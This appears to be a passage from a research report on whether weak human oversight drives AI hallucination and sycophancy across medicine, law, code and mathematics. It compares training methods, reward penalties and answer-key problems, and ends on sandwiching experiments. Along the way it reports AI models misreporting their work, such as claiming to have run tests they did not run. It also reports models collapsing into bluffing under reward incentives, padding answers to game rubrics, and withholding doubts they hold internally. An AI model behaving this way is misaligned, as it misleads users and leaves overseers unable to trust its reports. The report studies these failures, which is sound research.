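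Doctors' notes are usually accurate, so it is reasonable for a model to trust a discharge note more than a social media post, but models also accepted claims that were clearly false. Accepting them isn't quite sycophancy, because the claims come from a document and the user may have no opinion about them. Still, results within medicine can vary considerably when only the source changes. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that asking models explicitly about fallacies generally helped them detect the problem, though not in every model or dataset.

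### Where the prediction holds and where it fails

The contrast between code and medicine fits the weak-oversight hypothesis best. All 15 models without search had lower rates in coding than on medical guidelines, even though scoring whole answers put coding at a disadvantage. SycEval also estimated more regressive changes in medicine than in mathematics, but this is much weaker evidence because of the problem with first answers.

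Law fits poorly with the idea that models fabricate more where their answers are harder to check. It has far fewer automatic checks than code, yet GPT-5 and GPT-5.2-thinking each fabricated at almost the same rate in both fields, and DeepSeek-Reasoner fabricated less in law. Differences between raters also don't obviously explain the large gap between law and medicine, which disappeared when Opus 4.5 could search. *BrokenMath* is evidence against the idea that a field with verifiers is safe from sycophancy.

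HalluHard leaves out mathematics, and SycEval leaves out law and code. Magesh and colleagues asked legal questions with false premises, but they used a different method and scoring, so their results can't fill SycEval's gap in law. HalluHard and SycEval also tested only finished models, so they can't show whether differences between domains grew during training on ratings.

None of these studies measured raters' false-approval rates. Researchers could start with HalluHard, whose judge has already marked thousands of claims. They could give paid raters a sample from each domain under ordinary time limits and count how many hallucinated claims the raters approve. If raters approved a similar share in law and medicine, weak oversight would be a poor explanation for the 32-point gap.

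## Training on automatic checks compared with training on ratings

Developers can train models on automatic checks in much of mathematics and code, but in less of medicine and law. If weak oversight makes models unreliable, models should have become reliable faster in mathematics and code than in medicine and law. The evidence for this is mixed, partly because a model can still learn to guess when it is trained on a check that never makes a mistake.

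### How RLVR works

A developer using RLVR starts with problems that a program can mark, such as equations with known solutions. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program marks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) uses a method called GRPO, which subtracts the average reward for a group of answers to the same problem from each answer's reward. The paper's experiments use groups of eight.

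Suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem, two of them correct, and each correct answer earns 1 while each wrong one earns 0. Subtracting the average of 0.25 gives each correct answer +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the two correct ones. If all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A human rater could still pick the least bad of eight wrong proofs, so ratings can guide a model on problems it never solves.

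A program can check whatever the model writes throughout training, while a reward model has to extrapolate from ratings of earlier answers. This may partly explain why false approvals rose much less when Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct work. But an automatic check usually covers less than a rating does, since a program that compares final answers ignores the argument behind them.

### Progress with and without automatic checks

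HalluHard, by Fan and colleagues, offers the closest thing to a fair comparison because it tests successive OpenAI models on the same questions in several domains. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2-thinking, the hallucination rate without web search fell by 18 percentage points in coding, 19 in law, 19 in medicine and 16 on research papers. Relative to the starting rate, it fell by more than a third in coding and law, a fifth in medicine and a sixth on research papers. Coding therefore improved more than medicine only in proportional terms, while law improved about as much as coding on either measure. The comparison is rough because these rates also depend on how much a model reasons before it answers.

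The table compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The coding results come from Artificial Analysis (2026) and the medical results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In the HealthBench tests, a grader marks answers against a list of criteria, and OpenAI adjusts the scores for length.

| Test | Field | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench v4.0 | Coding | 37% | 56% |
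| SWE-Atlas-QnA | Coding | 54% | 62% |
| DeepSWE | Coding | 72% | 68% |
| HealthBench Professional | Medicine | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench Hard | Medicine | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | Medicine | 95.5 | 95.5 |

Coding had both the largest gain and the only loss. Medicine had improved more in the previous generation, when the HealthBench Professional score rose 8.7 points from GPT-5.5's 51.8. In mathematics, the best score in First Proof's tests rose from six out of ten in June 2026 to nine in October. Human referees marked those proofs, so models have improved quickly even in a part of mathematics where the final test wasn't automatic.

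Results in law are mixed. GPT-5.1 invented a larger share of its citations than the best version of GPT-4o had more than a year earlier. But OpenAI's inexpensive models improved in Demir's test with legal holdings. GPT-4o-mini answered 67% of the original questions correctly, and GPT-6 Luna answered 78%. When none of the listed holdings was right, GPT-4o-mini still picked one 86% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-6 Luna.

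Comparisons like these leave a lot uncontrolled. Ten points on one test may be much harder to gain than ten on another, and HealthBench Consensus has almost no room left for improvement. Developers may also put more effort into coding because it sells. OpenAI describes Astra's training only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of its medical training used ratings and how much used checks. Skills a model learns on checkable problems may also carry over to medicine, which would make verifiers look less useful than they are.

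Most of these tests also measure ability, and a more able model can still hide its failures. Some OpenAI figures bear more directly on honesty. Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra on coding tasks chosen to provoke misleading reports, such as claiming to have run a test when it hadn't. Astra also made substantially fewer factual errors in conversations similar to those where users had caught earlier models' mistakes. Honesty therefore seems to have improved in both coding and ordinary conversation, but the figures don't show where it improved faster.

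### Reasoning models that rarely say "I don't know"

The best-known evidence that training on checks doesn't guarantee honesty comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and OpenAI trains its own with large-scale reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's PersonQA test, models answer questions about people using publicly available facts. OpenAI (2025) reports that o3 was right 59% of the time and hallucinated 33% of the time, compared with 47% and 16% for the older o1. The smaller o4-mini was right 36% of the time and hallucinated 48% of the time.

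If these are shares of all the questions, as the totals suggest, o1 left 37% of them unanswered and o3 only 8%. From o1 to o3, correct answers therefore rose by 12 percentage points and wrong ones by 17. OpenAI likewise says that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more accurate and more inaccurate ones. It also says that the cause needs more research. RLVR can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also trained o1 with reinforcement learning on its reasoning. On a second set of factual questions, SimpleQA, the hallucination rate rose only from 44% to 51%.

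Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, studied abstention more broadly, using over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright, for reasons such as a false premise or missing information. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with no weight given for the dog. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less, on average, than the ordinary models they were built from. They did worse even on mathematics and science problems with missing information, where they often invented the missing facts. Giving the models more room to reason generally made their answers more accurate but didn't make them abstain more, and sometimes made them abstain less.

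Those two models learned mainly by imitating reasoning that other models had written, so they aren't a direct test of RLVR. Kirichenko and colleagues have better evidence from Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. The first stage used example answers, the second used pairs of replies with one marked as better, and the third used RLVR on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. Abstention mostly improved in the first two stages and then got worse after RLVR. This is close to the opposite of what a simple theory of weak oversight predicts, because RLVR was the stage with the most objective reward.

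A small language model classified each reply as an abstention or not, and it agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. But a paper by other researchers, *KARL* (2026), also reports that standard RLVR tends to make models more confident and less likely to abstain.

### o3 on the Japanese bar exam

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) shows how a model can produce more correct material and more errors at the same time. Three models answered 21 questions from the written part of the exam. Law faculty marked the answers out of 100, and a law graduate then checked every reference to a statute or an earlier court decision. The results here are for models given only the questions, without sample answers or relevant statutes.

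| Model | References | Wrong references | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 681 | 236 (34.7%) | 29.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 144 | 21 (14.6%) | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 103 | 12 (11.7%) | 16.2 |

The wrong references include real provisions that the model misquoted as well as invented ones. o3 gave about 32 references per answer, of which about 21 were correct, while GPT-4o gave five, of which about four were correct. But o3's share of wrong references was also three times as high, so its errors aren't just a result of citing more.

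Some of that difference could come from which sources the models cited. Across the study, 67% of references to court decisions were wrong, compared with 15% of references to statutes, so citing more decisions would raise a model's error rate. Choi and colleagues don't give this breakdown for each model. Access to sources also mattered, since o3's error rate fell to 22.8% when the prompt included sample answers and the relevant statutes. The study can't isolate the effect of RLVR because o3 and GPT-4o differ in many other ways.

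The professors gave o3 almost twice GPT-4o's average mark, even though o3 made about 20 times as many wrong references. That may have been reasonable, because they were marking the whole legal argument. But only seven of their optional comments mentioned false legal sources in o3's answers, which had 539 wrong references across all three versions of the prompt. If a developer used marks like these as ratings, training would reward o3's way of writing, including its wrong references, more than GPT-4o's.

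Hallucination rates have not fallen steadily in newer models. On AA-Omniscience, the rate was 86% for GPT-5.5 and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It then dropped to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis, while accuracy rose by four points. The Next Web (2026) reports that a hallucination measure from OpenAI's own testing fell from 12.2% for Sol to 4.2% for Astra. So the tendency to guess can be reduced, but Astra still gives a wrong answer, rather than declining, on about half of the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

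### Penalties for wrong answers

A verifier that gives 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know" encourages guessing, much as credulous raters do. A penalty for wrong answers changes this. *KARL* and other recent work try to teach abstention through RLVR, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a common rule, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. A model with a chance q of being right expects q − λ(1 − q) from answering, which is better than abstaining when

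q > λ / (1 + λ).

If the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, is 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If λ is 3, it should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right. On PersonQA, the choice of λ changes which model scores higher. Without a penalty, o3 beats o1 by 59 to 47, but with λ = 1, o1 wins by 31 to 26. They tie when λ is about 0.7.

This works only if the checker rejects wrong answers. Suppose it approves every correct answer and a share f of the wrong ones, and each approved answer earns a reward of 1. With a penalty of λ = 3 and f = 40%, the model should answer whenever it is more than 58% likely to be right, rather than 75%. At f = 75%, it should always answer. A developer could raise the penalty to compensate, but would first have to know how often the checker approves wrong answers.

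Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, measured how well people could check models' answers to questions about images. They then trained the models with larger penalties for wrong answers on questions that people checked badly. Compared with training on accuracy alone, this raised accuracy on questions with hard-to-spot errors by 5.8 to 9.7 points in three models. It is encouraging that developers can aim training at the errors people miss, but the method requires knowing the correct answers, which developers often lack in medicine and law.

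Another approach rewards the model for stating its confidence accurately. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability c of being right, and loses (1 − c)² if it is right and c² if it is wrong. Its expected loss is smallest when c equals q, its real chance of being right, so exaggerating its confidence raises the expected loss. Jev, the most cautious of the decision models that Demir tested, was trained with a reward for probabilities that match outcomes. Demir then trained the small model Qwen3-8B to copy Jev's probabilities, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 50 points to under 3. Training on the correct answers instead reduced the gap just as much, although that version more often picked a wrong holding when none of the options was right. A lawyer could still use its probabilities to decide which answers to check.

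### When the program can check only one of the answers

For some questions, a program can confirm one answer but not the other. Bottman and Oblomkov give the example of a model that has to say whether a piece of code is correct. If the model reports a bug, it must also give an input that makes the code fail, which a test can confirm. But no set of tests can prove that the code is correct. In their experiments, the answer "correct" always earns a reward b, and a bug report earns r if the input makes the code fail and nothing if it doesn't.

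When the code has a bug, a model that bluffs by answering "correct" always earns the reward b. A model that honestly reports the bug earns r only if it finds an input that exposes it, which happens with probability p. Honesty therefore has the higher expected reward when pr > b. Bottman and Oblomkov's fine-tuned coding model found such an input 73.5% of the time, so a confirmed bug has to earn at least 1.36 times as much as an unchecked "correct". They tested this rule on logic puzzles, code and grade-school mathematics, and no model collapsed into bluffing when training began with pr above b.

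Slightly below that threshold, a good check can still restore honesty, because the model gets better at finding evidence as it trains. Bottman and Oblomkov compared this with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, at the model's original success rate. With pr at 95% of b on one version of the logic puzzles, all four models trained with the check first became less honest and then recovered, giving the honest answer 68–85% of the time. Honesty collapsed in all four models trained with the lottery. The lottery resembles a rater who approves the usual share of bug reports but can't tell which are valid, so the model gains nothing by improving its reports.

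Rewarding honest bug reports too generously can make models report bugs that don't exist. When pr was three times b, two coding models called about half of all correct programs buggy. For the same reason, a developer can't reward "I don't know" too generously. In the mathematics experiments, that answer earned a guaranteed reward, and a model that collapsed there stopped attempting the problems.

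These experiments used small models on simplified tasks, but the results help distinguish the information a model holds from what it outputs. In one set of logic puzzles, a simple classifier could still recover the right answer from the internal activity of a model that had collapsed into bluffing. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models often represent internally that a problem has no solution but don't include this in their answers. Kirichenko and colleagues found doubts in models' written reasoning that were missing from the final answers. If models already hold the relevant information, better rewards may be enough to make them more honest, at least on questions like these.

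### Rubrics in medicine

Developers can't check most medical advice with a program, but they can list specific criteria for scoring it. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give five points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, give two for asking about their medicines, and subtract five for advising them to wait until morning. A grading model marks which criteria the answer meets, and developers can use the total as a reward in training.

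People still decide what goes into the rubric and how much each item counts. NOHARM's answer key took a lot of expert work, even though a model did the grading.

Rubrics can also reward padding. OpenAI warns that longer answers have more chances to meet HealthBench's criteria, so a model could raise its score by writing more without giving better advice. OpenAI therefore subtracts 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 3,818 characters, which lowered its score by 5.4 points, more than the 4.2 points that Astra gained over Sol. Training on the uncorrected score would reward longer answers. The size of the correction is another human judgment, since some long answers contain something the patient needs.

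A rubric may also stop being informative as models improve. OpenAI believes that the original HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, meaning that much of their remaining gap to a perfect score may be noise in the marking. If so, further training on that score could teach a model the quirks of the rubric and its grader. OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional instead, because gains on it have been a better predictor of gains on other tests that the company keeps separate.

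### Citation checks in law

A legal citation is easier to turn into a reward, because a program can look up the case in a database. The reward also has to encourage the model to cite something, or the safest answer would have no citations. Suppose a model gained 1 point for each correct reference and lost λ points for each wrong one. On the Japanese exam, o3 would score 445 − 236λ and GPT-4o would score 91 − 12λ, so o3 would score higher unless λ was above about 1.6. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary check by a lawyer, so someone would have to choose λ by judgment.

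A lookup would remove most of the incentive to invent cases, but a developer would need a lawyer or another model to read the decision and catch misgrounding. Tests by Liu and colleagues imply that GPT-5 would approve roughly 60% of correct citations and 16% of wrong ones, while Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8 would approve about 93% and 37%. Both would approve correct citations much more often than wrong ones, so if their mistakes were random, training on their verdicts should reduce errors over time.

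Automatic citation checkers make systematic mistakes. GPT-5 missed misgrounded citations more often than invented cases, so a model trained on its verdicts could learn to cite real cases for claims they don't support. The model could also learn to avoid obscure cases that the database lacks, even when one of them is the best authority. A developer could have lawyers read a random sample of the citations the checker approved and track whether the share that is misgrounded grows during training.

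## Other explanations for the differences between domains

Medicine, law, mathematics and code differ in how easily people can check an answer, but also in how much text a model can learn from, how fast the facts change and how often experts agree. Any of these other differences could produce a gap in error rates even if every rater were perfect. Some exaggerate the effect of weak oversight and others hide it, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

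### How models can fabricate without fooling a rater

The most serious rival explanation is in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They argue that models acquire the tendency to state falsehoods in pretraining, when they learn to predict text, and that the way developers score models afterwards preserves it. Neither step requires a rater to approve a wrong answer.

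The first half of the argument connects writing true statements with recognizing them. Suppose a test mixes valid statements and errors in equal numbers, and we use a model to sort them by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. A model that sorts badly must be giving too much probability to false statements or too little to true ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that

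error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid statements and errors. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, as the gap between how often the model and its training text produce statements above the threshold. For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the second term is tiny, and pretraining pushes δ towards zero. A model that missorts 10% of statements should therefore write false ones at least about 20% of the time. This holds even if the training text contains no errors.

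A model can learn spelling from examples because it follows patterns, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. For facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get capital cities wrong, because they appear often.

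Differences in how many facts appear only once in the training text could create differences between domains before anyone rates an answer. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of the facts about Python libraries appear only once, compared with 40% of the recommendations in medical guidelines. The minimum hallucination rates would then be about 5% and 40%. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) makes a related distinction between arbitrary facts, which a model has to observe, and systematic facts, which follow from rules. Much of mathematics is systematic, while the page number of a court's remark is arbitrary. This explanation therefore predicts much the same ranking of domains as weak oversight does.

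Simulations by Miao and Kearns support the link between one-off facts and hallucination, according to the same paper. But *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier bound, from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough, unless one adds an assumption about how probability is spread across facts. One-off facts also don't explain very well why models have often invented references, because publications usually appear many times, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network simply stores titles less reliably than a database does. The same may be true of well-known court cases.

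The second half of the argument is that benchmark scoring rewards guessing. The 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank it below an answer containing hallucinations. A developer who picks the model with the highest accuracy will tend to pick one that guesses.

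Kalai and colleagues gave four models the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA to show the downside of caution. Each model then answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers in the table are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
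| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

GPT-5 made about a third as many errors with the check, but it would have dropped on any leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy. The models were also overconfident when the instructions explained the scoring. When the penalty for a wrong answer was equivalent to three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Anyone can look up the answers to these questions, so models can be badly overconfident even where checking is easy.

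### What this leaves for raters to explain

The theorem applies to models straight after pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination isn't inevitable after that. A system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. Later training must therefore be failing to remove the tendency to guess. Kalai and colleagues blame accuracy-based scoring, but their experiment shows only that such scoring would penalize a more cautious model, not that any developer rejected one for that reason.

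The two explanations also predict different patterns of overconfidence. If accuracy-based scoring were the main cause, models should guess at least as readily in mathematics and code as in medicine when they are equally unsure, because at least three of the ten benchmarks test mathematics or code and none is specifically about medicine or law. If credulous raters were the main cause, models should guess more readily in medicine.

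Benchmark scoring explains sycophancy less well than human ratings do, because a typical benchmark question doesn't include a user's opinion for the model to agree with. Human raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, according to research summarized in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models also inherit raters' preference for confident, fluent answers, which would add to the pressure from benchmarks.

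Two other findings need a separate explanation. Wen and colleagues found that wrong answers became more persuasive while accuracy barely changed, and accuracy-based scoring does not reward persuasiveness. The theory is also about false statements, so it doesn't cover a treatment plan that omits a necessary test but contains nothing false.

Ratings can reduce fabrication too. Kalai and colleagues' preprint lists RLHF among the methods that have made models less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. We would expect this if ratings work well where raters know the truth, although such falsehoods may simply be easier to train away.

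The preprint also reprints a rare comparison of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. Raters who reward confidence could cause this, but so could almost any training that stops rewarding accurate prediction of text. The comparison also doesn't show that GPT-4 fabricated more afterwards. The 2023 forerunner of this work says that post-training tends to reduce hallucination but worsen calibration. Because the comparison combines all the questions, it can't show whether calibration worsened more in medicine than in mathematics.

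### Harder tasks

Differences in difficulty usually make the effect of weak oversight look larger than it is, because questions that are hard for the model are often hard for the rater too. Error rates and false-approval rates would then rise together even if ratings had no influence on the model.

Tasks that are hard for models but easy for people help to separate the effects of task difficulty from those of weak oversight. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, an error any rater could have corrected. The likely cause is that the model processes text in fragments instead of letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model got the right answer by spelling the word out. An error can therefore persist for reasons unrelated to oversight.

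Benchmark designers can push the bias in the other direction by discarding easy questions in every field, which makes the fields look more alike. This may have happened with AA-Omniscience. It would be better to match tasks on something that doesn't depend on the model, such as how long an expert needs to do them, though an hour of legal research and an hour of algebra can be hard in different ways.

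### Scarce, outdated and missing sources

Weak oversight will also seem to matter more than it does if the fields with the weakest raters are the ones with the least training text. Much code is public, while many medical journals and legal databases charge for access. The gap between Elixir and Python in HalluHard suggests that scarcity of training text matters even when people can check both languages equally well.

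Scarcity might also explain why models did worse on medical guidelines than on court cases. Later decisions restate important holdings, so a model may read the same holding dozens of times, while a detailed recommendation may appear in only one guideline. Testing this would require counting how often such facts occur in a model's training text. A simpler approach is to vary scarcity within one field. Fan and colleagues wrote half of their research questions about obscure papers and half about famous ones, which allows that comparison, and the raters' task should be about equally hard in each half.

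Changing facts make models look worse in medicine and law than in mathematics, where a valid proof stays valid. Text accumulated over years may contain an old rule far more often than its replacement, so a model can repeat advice that used to be correct. But new versions of software libraries also rename or remove functions, so changing facts don't clearly distinguish code from medicine. Their effect can also be hard to tell apart from that of weak oversight, because a rater who trained ten years ago may have learned the same outdated rule and approve it.

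Fan and colleagues reduced this problem by using guidelines that were publicly available before 2023, so recent models could have learned them. Guidelines revised since then could still cause problems if a model answers a question about the old version by describing the new one.

The products also change over time. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that Magesh and colleagues ran their legal tests in spring 2024, before Lexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Westlaw released CoCounsel that August. Comparing those results with a 2026 study of medicine would confuse the difference between fields with two years of progress.

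Models without access to search also look worse in fields where the exact wording of a source matters. For Claude Opus 4.5, search removed most of the gap between medicine and law. But Kalai and colleagues point out that models still have an incentive to guess when the search fails. LLRX describes a test in which Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. The tool found a real but obscure opinion by another judge and attributed it to Wilgarten.

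A paywall can keep both the model and the rater from accessing a source, so the effects of missing retrieval and weak oversight occur together in ordinary data. Separating them would take an experiment that gives the source to only the model or only the rater.

### Questions that divide experts

Some questions have more than one defensible answer, and expertise cannot settle them. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) studied this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, using yes-or-no classifications of texts from 14 political science papers, such as whether a text treats climate change as a security issue. Thirteen models, the three researchers (PhD students in the field) and 165 crowd workers applied the same written instructions.

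As a check, the team recruited five specialists with doctorates, two for the climate task and three for a fiscal policy task. Each specialist labelled the ten texts from their task on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The table shows how often two people gave the same label.

| Pair | Texts where models agreed | Texts where models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 93% | 60% |
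| Two of the researchers | 93% | 60% |
| Two crowd workers | 60% | 66% |
| A specialist and a crowd worker | 68% | 66% |

If both labels are equally common, two people guessing at random agree half the time, so 60% agreement is low for people who have published on the subject or work in it.

Ambiguous questions can make weak oversight look more harmful than it is. If a question has two defensible answers and the answer key contains only one, a model that gives the other is marked wrong, and a rater who approves it seems to have missed an error. A field with many such questions will show more apparent model errors and false approvals, even though neither the model nor the rater was wrong on those questions.

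Disagreement among experts can have a large effect on a model's measured error rate. Suppose a share p of experts prefer the more popular answer to a yes-or-no question. Two randomly chosen experts then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree 60% of the time, p is about 72%, so a model that always gives the popular answer will match a single expert's answer key only about 72% of the time. If they agree 93% of the time, the same model can match the key about 96% of the time. These are upper limits, because the average match is lower if some questions are more contested than others. One model could therefore appear to have an error rate of about 4% in one field and 28% in another.

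The crowd workers' results suggest a way to tell ambiguity from weak oversight. On the clear texts, specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time but with crowd workers only 68%, so those questions had answers that specialists could find and crowd workers often missed. On the contested texts, specialists agreed with crowd workers slightly more than with one another, so replacing the crowd workers with specialists would have made the labels little more consistent. In medicine or law, researchers could look for questions on which experts agree with one another but ordinary raters disagree with them, because most of the harm from weak oversight should occur on those questions.

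Each column of the table is based on only 20 texts, and classifying a political text is very different from treating a patient. Experts who labelled models' work in other fields seem to have agreed fairly well. LLRX cites a kappa of 0.77 for the legal labels used by Magesh and colleagues, close to the 0.784 in NOHARM, though the tasks were different.

Better instructions can also resolve some of the disagreement. For a task on how government advisers discuss an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three researchers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detailed medical rubrics may also help. But a rubric can produce agreement by picking one side of a real dispute, and the model then learns that side as though it were settled.

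### Mistakes in the answer key

The experts who write answer keys can also be wrong, as with the faulty problems in FrontierMath. If the mistakes are random, they generally exaggerate the error rate of a good model, so a field with unreliable keys will look harder for models than it is. For example, a model that gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong will appear to get 11.6% wrong if 2% of the key is mistaken, and 26% wrong if 20% is.

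Mistakes that experts share with the model make both the model and its raters look more accurate than they are. If a specialist and a model both learned an outdated dose, the answer key will mark the wrong dose as correct, and a rater who approves it will look competent. Such errors are probably most common in the fields where people are worst at checking, so a low measured error rate is less reassuring in medicine than in arithmetic.

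Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by using an answer key that doesn't depend on expert opinion. A biopsy can settle a disputed diagnosis, and a proof checker can reject a step that every referee accepted. No comparable check is available for most legal arguments or treatment plans.

### Why court cases don't give an error rate

The number of cases in Charlotin's database depends on how many filings used AI, how many of those contained errors, and how many of the errors a court noticed, but none of these three figures is public.

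The database's total can rise even when the error rate falls. Suppose, using invented figures, that in one year lawyers use AI for 100,000 filings, 2% of them contain a serious error, and courts detect one in ten of those. The database gains 200 cases. The next year, lawyers use AI for 300,000 filings, the error rate falls to 1%, and courts detect one in five. The database gains 600 cases, three times as many as the year before.

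Detection is probably improving, since judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for. LLRX describes *United States v. Farris*, an April 2026 case in which the Sixth Circuit found false quotations and misleading arguments in briefs prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. All the authorities were real, so a search for nonexistent cases would have found nothing. As more courts check quotations as well as case names, they will find more errors even if lawyers don't make more.

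Counts like these also make law look worse than other fields, because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to expose a bad citation and judges publish their findings. A wrong recommendation in a doctor's draft reply seldom reaches anyone with a similar reason to expose it, and may leave no public record.

To estimate a real error rate, researchers could draw a random sample of filings and check every citation, whether or not anyone had complained. They would need to know which filings used AI, perhaps from a confidential survey. They would also need to compare the results with filings from before 2022, because lawyers misquoted cases then too.

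### Not knowing who rated what

Outsiders don't know which raters judged which answers, so they have to guess where oversight was weak. Wrong guesses usually make the effect of weak oversight look smaller than it is. Suppose models get 40% of tasks wrong where oversight was weak and 20% wrong where it was strong. If researchers put 30% of each kind of task in the wrong group, the two groups will have error rates of 34% and 26%, a difference of 8 points instead of 20.

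Developers may also choose raters in response to models' failures. If a laboratory hires cardiologists because its model is bad at cardiology, cardiology could have the best raters and still have the worst answers. Someone looking only at the results might wrongly conclude that expert raters make answers worse.

### Comparing changes instead of final gaps

Researchers can deal with some of these problems by comparing how much results change in each domain during training. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes any gap between domains that existed before training.

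| Field | Errors before post-training | Errors after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters can check answers | 30% | 15% | −15 points |
| Raters can't check answers | 45% | 38% | −7 points |
| Gap | 15 points | 23 points | +8 points |

Of the 23-point gap in the finished model, 15 points existed before post-training, perhaps because the second field had less training text or harder questions. Someone who tested only the finished model would miss this and might blame the whole gap on weak oversight. By this calculation, weak oversight explains at most the remaining eight points. Errors also fell in the second field, but by less, so the example gives no sign that the ratings did damage.

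We can attribute even the eight-point shortfall to oversight only if both fields would otherwise have improved equally. If scarce text or harder questions would have limited the second field to a seven-point improvement anyway, oversight had no effect. The estimate also depends on whether equal improvement means the same drop in percentage points or the same proportional drop in errors. Post-training halved the errors in the first field. If it would otherwise have halved them in the second, the error rate there would have fallen to 22.5%, and the shortfall would be 15.5 points instead of eight. We cannot tell from the four percentages which assumption is right.

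The estimate would also be imprecise. If each of the four percentages came from a different set of 400 questions, the margin of error on the eight-point estimate would be about nine points either way. Using the same questions before and after training would probably reduce it.

Published results are rarely detailed enough for even this rough calculation. Companies usually let outsiders test only the finished model, so the first column is missing. A pretrained model's error rate is also hard to compare with a chatbot's, because a pretrained model continues text and may not answer the question. Post-training mixes ratings, automatic checks and example answers, often in different proportions for different fields. A smaller improvement in law could therefore come from fewer automatic checks, even if no rater approved a mistake.

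Fan and colleagues compared fields, and Wen and colleagues tested models before and after training, but neither group did both. Researchers could do both by giving HalluHard's questions to the copies of Tülu 3 from each stage of training and seeing whether the gap between fields widened when training on preferences began. They would still have to find out how well whoever chose the preferred replies could judge medicine and law.

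## Experiments that change the rater and keep the task fixed

When researchers compare different fields, they struggle to separate the effects of weak oversight from those of scarce training text, harder questions and faulty answer keys. They can avoid much of this problem by having different raters judge the same model's answers to the same questions. If doctors and laypeople judge the same 200 medical answers, the difficulty of the questions and the model's knowledge are the same for both groups. A mistake in the answer key can still favour doctors who learned the same mistake.

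These experiments are less realistic than studies of working doctors or lawyers. Researchers need known answers to score the raters, so they mostly use multiple-choice questions instead of treatment plans or legal briefs. They also tend to make raters non-experts by hiding a document or setting a short time limit, because real specialists are expensive. But a rater who only lacks a document may do well once a model quotes the right sentence from it, while a layperson may not understand a quoted sentence about drug doses.

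### Sandwiching

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra noted that GPT-3 seemed to know enough to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but tended to write like them. She proposed "sandwiching" such a model between two groups of people. Those who know less than the model try to get good work out of it, and those who know more judge whether they succeeded. The experts must not contribute to the training, or the experiment would test only whether a model can learn from experts.

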